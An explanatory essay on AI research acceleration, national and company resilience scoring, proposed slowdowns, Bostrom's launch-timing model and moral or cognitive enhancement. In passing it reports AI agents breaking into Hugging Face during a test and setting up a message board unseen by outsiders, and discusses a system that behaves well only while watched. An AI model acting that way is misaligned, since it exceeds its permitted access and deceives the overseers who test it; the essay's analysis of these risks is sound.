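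The obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor describe are weak inside an AI company. The people who invent the tool are also its first users, they already know how to program, and no regulator has to approve their experiments. The stages can therefore follow each other within weeks. The remaining obstacle is that capable models do not always work reliably. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

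The figures for AI-led research also sound more dramatic than their effect on speed. Suppose AI did 26% of the work instantly and people took as long as before over the rest:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

Research would then go 35% faster at most, and less in practice, because AI also takes time and people have to check its work. This fits the evidence that no self-sustaining acceleration has begun. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into a single index. The best models have gained about 14 points a year on that index since September 2024, with no clear jump in 2026. AI may still be contributing to progress, since progress may be getting harder and AI may be making up for that.

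Under the same formula, the speed-up would be twofold at 50% and tenfold at 90%, unless a shortage of computing power held everything back. An acceleration could therefore be hard to see for years and then become obvious within months. Amodei thinks the acceleration has started, and wrote in September that AI systems improving themselves "is starting to happen across the industry". The public measures do not yet show an acceleration, but they would probably show it late.

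### Dangers that do not wait for adoption

Slow adoption protects people best from harms that require many users. AI cannot put a large share of a country out of work until a great many employers have reorganised, and meanwhile governments can watch the employment figures, retrain people and change taxes. Slow adoption gives less protection against a terrorist who wants help with a weapon, because that takes only one user. An AI system that acts against its developer's wishes may not need any customers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own tests, so low adoption among other firms made no difference.

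Narayanan and Kapoor think risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, and that organisations will not trust a system with important decisions until it has done well at less important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips quickly stole them, its owner would switch it off. This is a sensible account of how a bank or hospital behaves, but AI companies routinely give agents computing power and access to their internal systems for research. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave out military AI, although a government that fears a rival can order its armed forces to adopt a system before anyone fully trusts it.

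Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence rests partly on a prediction that AI will not be much better than trained people at certain tasks, including persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. They had already objected that charitable giving is a poor test, because people often give willingly. The prediction could therefore still be right, but it looks less likely than it did in 2025.

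Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences outside the AI model, for example by fixing weak software, filtering suspicious emails and screening people who try to buy the materials for a biological weapon. These defences are worth having, since they also work against human attackers. But the institutions that are slow to adopt AI would also be slow to adopt the defences. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves note that air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the last century. Slow adoption protects a hospital's staff from losing their jobs, but it also leaves the hospital's computers easier to attack, because replacing old software may take years while an attacker can start using a new model on the day it comes out.

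## Measuring readiness, and the case for and against delay

A government that wants good defences in place before a more capable AI model is released needs to know how good its current ones are. Researchers have only begun to work out how to measure this. If a country is unready, its government can strengthen its defences or join others in trying to delay the danger.

### Scoring a country

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) borrows a method from disaster research, in which experts score a town or country on many small facts that should affect how well it gets through a flood or an earthquake. The paper sorts such facts into coping capacity, adaptive capacity and vulnerability. Vulnerability means the background conditions that expose a society to harm, such as poverty or heavy dependence on online services. Nobody can observe a capacity directly,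 so the paper uses stand-ins, such as the number of hospital beds for the strength of a health system.

They tried the framework on Australia, for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological attacks that use advanced AI. The table shows some of their findings on cyberattacks.

| Category | Indicator | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | People who use the internet | 97.1% |
| Vulnerability | Businesses with ten or more staff that suffered a cyberattack | 30.5%, against an average of 19.5% in rich countries |
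| Coping capacity | Software developers on the website GitHub, as a stand-in for security staff | 1.8 million, 19th in the world |
| Coping capacity | A national centre that responds to attacks | Yes, open 24 hours a day |
| Adaptive capacity | Businesses that say they take preventive measures | 70% |
| Adaptive capacity | Government bodies that met the required security practices in 2024 | 15% |

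A United Nations agency also put Australia in its top group of countries for cybersecurity. The break-in at the Medicare portal in June 2026 was an unplanned test of these scores. Services Australia learned of it 84 days later, and only because OpenAI sent an email. The 15% figure was a much better guide to this outcome than the international ranking or the existence of a response centre. One incident cannot validate a framework, but this one suggests that evidence of what organisations do is more useful than evidence of what they have set up.

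The same problem affects the biological scores, many of which come from the Global Health Security Index. The 2019 index ranked the United States first for preparedness and Britain second. Both countries then had some of the highest COVID death rates among rich countries in the first year of the pandemic. The index measured things like plans and laboratories, but not how well leaders would use them.

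Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that their prototype cannot show whether Australia is ready. They did not add the indicators into a total, and they had no standard of adequate resilience or comparable figures for other countries. Up-to-date data were often hard to find. For one item, a comparison of Australia's emergency health plan with NATO standards, their table includes a grade of B-minus from the AI model Claude. They did identify weak points, including medical stockpiles and the lack of any rule requiring sellers of synthetic DNA to screen orders. This list is still useful, because a government can fix a weak point without knowing its overall score.

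### Companies, and what nobody measures yet

*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) adapts the framework to companies that supply AI agents, and tries it on Microsoft. A company makes society more vulnerable when more customers depend on its agents, especially in essential services. It can help customers cope by supplying tools that show when an agent is going wrong, and help them adapt by reporting failures so that others can avoid repeating them. The assessment relies on documents Microsoft has published, which can leave things out. For example, an outsider reading OpenAI's published documents in June 2026 would not have learned about the message board its agents had set up.

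The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, as summarised by Simons and colleagues, says that the benefits of resilience are spread so widely that each company or agency has reason to spend too little on it, and that governments are still deciding how to fund and evaluate it. A hospital that updates its software, for example, also protects its suppliers and patients but pays the whole cost. Simons and colleagues also warn that companies can use talk of resilience to make everyone else responsible for adjusting to their products.

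The framework does not cover loss of control. Gandhi and colleagues considered adding it, but decided that researchers had not yet defined the risk clearly enough to score a country against it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write the general worry as a subtraction:

gap = what AI systems can do − what people can understand, monitor and interrupt

Neither side of the formula has an agreed measure, so it cannot yet produce a number. Even a widening gap would not prove that controls were inadequate, since they might have started with plenty of margin.

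The indicators also don't measure how quickly a government would notice a problem and act, although readiness depends on it. Each score describes a country on only one date. Governments could measure this speed fairly directly. A security team could stage a harmless break-in on an agency's public website and time how long the agency took to detect it, and how long the news took to reach someone with the authority to shut the site down. The government could then compare the result, in days, with how quickly AI models improve.

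### Calls to slow down

Some people want more time because they think society cannot become ready in the time it has. On 9 July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*. Its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The new scenario sets out what the group would like to happen instead. According to Lawfare, it tests the policy by describing in detail how it might work in practice, a method the group calls "scenario scrutiny".

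In Plan A, the United States and China agree to a slowdown that each can verify, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 rather than in the next few years. Axios' *First look* reports that several companies in several countries would develop AI slowly and share "everything but the model weights", so that outsiders could check their safety work. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group behind Plan A, told Semafor that its members are "not exactly de-growthers". Rodriguez and Cox write that economic growth would still roughly double every year during the slowdown. Taken literally, this means that annual growth starting at 3% would reach 96% after five years. In the early Industrial Revolution, output per worker in Britain took about sixty years to rise by half, and Parliament could not keep up. Plan A would therefore give governments more time to prepare for superintelligence, but they would have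 to cope with the fastest economic change in history during that time.

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a more modest request, *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison later counted 1,324. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a pause, because the world currently "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of progress. They did not ask for a pause itself, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes.

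The government had already shown it could delay products. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. But delaying a release does not stop a company from using the model for its own research, which is what the employees wanted to be able to slow.

Others want a ban. The AI Safety Newsletter describes an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, with over 50,000 signatories, that calls for a moratorium on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely, and strong public support. The 2015 summit set a similar condition for editing embryos, and both conditions have the same weakness, since nobody has said how to tell when they have been met.

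### Why companies do not simply stop

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that AI developers increasingly agree that progress may have to slow, but each thinks it would lose too much by slowing down alone. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each company would prefer to race even if it knew the others would slow down, so an agreement would need penalties. But if each company would willingly slow down as long as the others did, an agreement would mainly need a way to check that they had. The employees' letter suggests that at least some people inside the companies see their situation the second way, though signing a letter is much easier than giving up a lead.

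Amodei's change of position during 2026 illustrates this problem. In January he called a substantial slowdown untenable, because other companies would continue if one stopped, and authoritarian countries would continue even if all the democracies stopped. In September, after the break-ins by AI agents, he argued that the industry had to slow down. He proposed placing external evaluators in each company, then coordinating within the industry, then cooperating globally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, a step it could take alone. The other two steps still depend on rivals agreeing, so the problem he raised in January remains the main obstacle.

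Plan A has the same difficulty on a larger scale. An agreement between the United States and China would have to survive several changes of government, and inspectors would have to tell what a data centre was computing. The AI Futures Project has since worked on the second problem, and in November it proposed verifying reports of how companies use their computing power and moving some of that power to other uses. That month it also published a forecast titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. If the forecast is right, governments have very little time to negotiate a delay.

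### Bostrom's model of when to launch

Delay also has a downside that most calls for a slowdown hardly mention. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom argues that a superintelligence with good aims could prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing. He therefore asks what timing would give people alive today the longest life expectancy.

The simplest version compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom takes the average person to have about 40 years left. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries die at a rate of about 0.07% a year, and someone who kept that rate forever would live about 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it lengthens expected life when

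(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400 ≈ 97%

Hardly anyone would accept a 97% chance of death on these terms, and the model does not imply that they should if they could wait. Bostrom's next step is to let safety research reduce the risk over time. He derives the wait that maximises expected life:

best wait = (1 ÷ *r*) × ln[*p* × (*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the risk of catastrophe if the launch happened today, and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ (1 in 40) before a successful launch and *m*₁ (1 in 1,400) after it. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best wait is zero. The table shows the resulting waits in years.

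| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 13.8 | 4.6 | 1.9 |

Long waits make sense only when the risk starts high and falls fairly slowly. A short wait is enough if the risk falls very fast, and if it hardly falls at all, waiting adds little safety while people die in the meantime.

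The formula also gives the risk level at which to stop waiting, which doesn't depend on the initial risk. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19%. Waiting another year would then lower the chance of catastrophe by about 2 percentage points, but this would be offset by the roughly 2% of people who would die that year and miss a launch that would have saved them. People who call the model reckless are objecting to results like this one, in which the best policy is to launch despite a nearly one in five chance of killing everybody.

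### The case for a late, short pause

Safety research probably won't progress at a steady rate. Researchers don't yet have artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most human mental work, so they have to study weaker systems and guess how AGI will differ. Once they have it, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at that point, lasting perhaps a year or so, before the easier problems run out.

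Suppose the risk is 20% when AGI first exists, halves during the first year of study, and then falls by only 10% a year. By the formula, developers should wait out the first year, which brings the risk down to 10%, and then launch at once. If the risk also fell by 10% a year before AGI existed, a year's delay at that stage would only have lowered it from 20% to 18%. This is the reasoning behind Bostrom's motto, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would have developers move quickly until they have AGI, then pause for months or a few years before using it widely.

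He adds safety tests in a later version. The developers initially think the risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, which average 50%. A system with a risk of 80%, for example, fails each test 80% of the time. If nothing else changed, a single pass would lower the average estimate from 50% to about 20%. The developers should therefore decide in advance how to respond to the results instead of fixing a date. But the calculation assumes that more dangerous systems fail more often. Yudkowsky and Soares fear a system that behaves well because it knows it is being watched. Such a system would pass every test, which would make the developers more confident even though the risk hadn't fallen.

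A late pause also has to start at the right moment, probably under heavy commercial pressure. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading company using its lead for extra safety work, because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he notes that current leads are a few months long, so the pause might not cover even the first year of rapid progress. For a longer pause, he suggests that the United States and China could agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle. Governments could not develop such inspections in a few weeks, so even people who accept Bostrom's case for speed have a good reason to support the employees' request for tools now.

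Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. Research might move to secret military projects or less careful countries. If computer chips kept improving during the pause, AI could advance suddenly afterwards, before society had time to get used to weaker systems. A temporary ban might also become permanent. These are reasons to design a pause carefully, and several count more against an early, open-ended ban than against a short suspension with a clear purpose.

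### What the model leaves out

The calculations are sensitive to some questionable assumptions. In Bostrom's formula, one person in forty dies each year, which gives the right average lifespan but the wrong timing, because most deaths come in old age. The 170,000 deaths a day add up to about 62 million a year, or 0.76% of the world's 8.2 billion people. If the formula used that death rate, and risk fell by 10% a year, the risk level at which to stop waiting would drop from 19% to about 6%. The best wait from a starting risk of 20% would rise from eight months to about eleven years. A delay until 2040 would then look less extreme, even if only people now alive counted.

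The 97% figure also depends on very long lives. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average person's remaining 40, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. And the figure assumes that people value a year of life a thousand years from now as much as next year. If each year counts for 3% less than the one before, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 44%. Bostrom considers both changes and allows for people who dislike gambling with their lives. The best delays in his models then grow but mostly remain modest.

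Leaving out future generations matters much more. Suppose humanity would otherwise last a million years. Delaying a good future by one year would then lose a millionth of it, so the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than one in a million. Bostrom showed in 2003 that even very long delays can be best if future generations count. Delay would stop being worthwhile only once other dangers, such as nuclear war, added as much extinction risk each year as safety work removed. His earlier and later papers reach such different conclusions mainly because only the earlier one includes future generations.

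Haggstrom objects that most living people don't share the preferences in the model either. He thinks the average person, offered a thousand years of life at a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse, would find the question absurd. Bostrom does allow for love of family, but he argues that it roughly cancels out, since grandparents want the young to be safe and the young want their grandparents to live. This doesn't address the fact that people can also care whether humanity continues at all. Bostrom has replied to such critics that concern for existing people may be just one part of a more complicated ethics, and that it is worth finding out what each part implies, which is a fair defence of the research. He also says plainly that the paper does not support any particular policy, though readers are likely to remember its comparison with surgery longer than that caveat.

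The comparison with surgery leaves out consent. A heart patient chooses an operation and bears the risk himself, while a company that launched superintelligence would impose the risk on eight billion people, most of whom it had never asked. Haggstrom thinks that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but he considers the consent of a solid majority of the world's population a reasonable minimum. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose than others do. That is a good reason to ask them, but it does not show what they would answer.

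Adding up years of life has a further problem. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk could also stand for the share of people who die. The simple model would then count a launch that was certain to kill 97% of humanity and give the other 3% about 1,400 years each as a slight improvement, because the average would be 42 years per person (0.03 × 1,400). Most people would call this mass murder. Bostrom also discusses giving extra weight to those who are worst off, which could rule out such a launch, but the simple model doesn't include that weighting.

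### Improving people's morals first

Delay would give institutions time to improve, but the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in a 2008 article and in their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012) that the people who run them also need improving. They start from the observation that it is easier to harm than to help. One person with a gun can kill a crowd in minutes, but hardly anyone gets the chance to save that many lives. As technology advances, smaller groups can do more damage, until a few people might be able to make worthwhile life on Earth impossible.

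Persson and Savulescu think human morality evolved for small groups with simple tools. People care about relatives and neighbours but feel little for strangers, and a million deaths do not move them a thousand times as much as a thousand deaths. They feel more responsible for harm they cause than for harm they allow, and hardly responsible for harm they cause together with millions of others. Moral education has helped, but Persson and Savulescu think it works too slowly, so they want research into moral enhancement, the use of drugs or genetic changes to strengthen dispositions such as altruism and a sense of justice. They also warned in 2008 that making people cleverer without making them morally better would be dangerous, because it would speed up the development and misuse of weapons.

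There is real evidence that biology affects moral behaviour, but it offers little hope of a simple treatment. In a 2010 experiment by Molly Crockett and colleagues, volunteers who took an antidepressant became less willing to approve of harming one person to save several others, and less likely to reject an unfair share of money. It is hard to say whether this made them more moral, because someone who will not punish unfairness may simply be easier to exploit. Carsten De Dreu and colleagues found that oxytocin, a hormone that can increase trust, made people favour their own group, so it would be a poor way to reduce the threat of war between groups.

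The most serious practical objection is that people who are not ready would have to design the treatment, choose who receives it and decide what counts as improvement. A government might define good character as obedience. Persson and Savulescu suggested in 2008 that a safe moral enhancement should probably be compulsory, since the people who most need it are the least likely to volunteer. The power to compel it would be among the most dangerous a state could have. The objection is not quite decisive, because flawed people have designed schools and courts that improve on their designers' behaviour. But that took centuries, with many chances to correct mistakes, and citizens who disliked a court could still object to it. If a government had altered its citizens' moral feelings, they might no longer want to object.

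Partial success could also be dangerous. If most people became gentler, the few who did not would find them easier to attack, as the invaders of the Chatham Islands found the Moriori. If one country treated its citizens and its rival did not, it might lose a war it would otherwise have deterred. Moral enhancement would have to reach nearly every person capable of causing a catastrophe, which is far harder than treating the average person. Persson and Savulescu judged that effective methods were probably a long way off.

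### Smarter people before smarter machines

A different proposal is to raise human intelligence before anyone builds superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, and suggest that a team of genetically engineered geniuses could eventually help the world through the transition. The appeal is that a very intelligent person would still have grown up among other people and would probably share most of their basic concerns, while nobody can reliably read the aims of a trained AI model. If making AI safe is mainly a hard intellectual problem, a few hundred exceptional researchers might solve what today's researchers cannot.

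This plan needs far more time than its supporters can count on. Embryo selection adds only a few IQ points at present, and nobody can yet edit an embryo safely. Even a child conceived in 2028 would not finish university until about 2050, so a ban would have to last at least ten years longer than the slowdown in Plan A. Ordinary politicians would have to maintain it throughout, and if they could, the world would already have solved much of the problem the geniuses were meant to solve.

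Improving adults would be much faster, but no drug or implant yet makes a healthy mind much cleverer. Enhancing adults might also backfire in the way Persson and Savulescu feared. Cleverer people would be better at making AI both safe and powerful, and companies would compete to hire them for both. A small group of exceptional researchers working under a firm ban might avoid this, but without the ban, enhancement could bring superintelligence sooner.

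Slowing ageing might help more than raising intelligence, because fewer people would die during a delay. Bostrom considers what would happen if people became confident that medicine would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years, without help from superintelligence. Waiting fifty years would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting nine and a half years does now, because the risk over the last 45 years would be only a tenth of what it usually is. Most people now alive could expect to survive the delay, and the strongest argument for hurrying would be much weaker. Nobody has such a treatment, and proving that one worked would take a long time. But researchers can pursue it without deciding what a good person is or waiting for a child to grow up.
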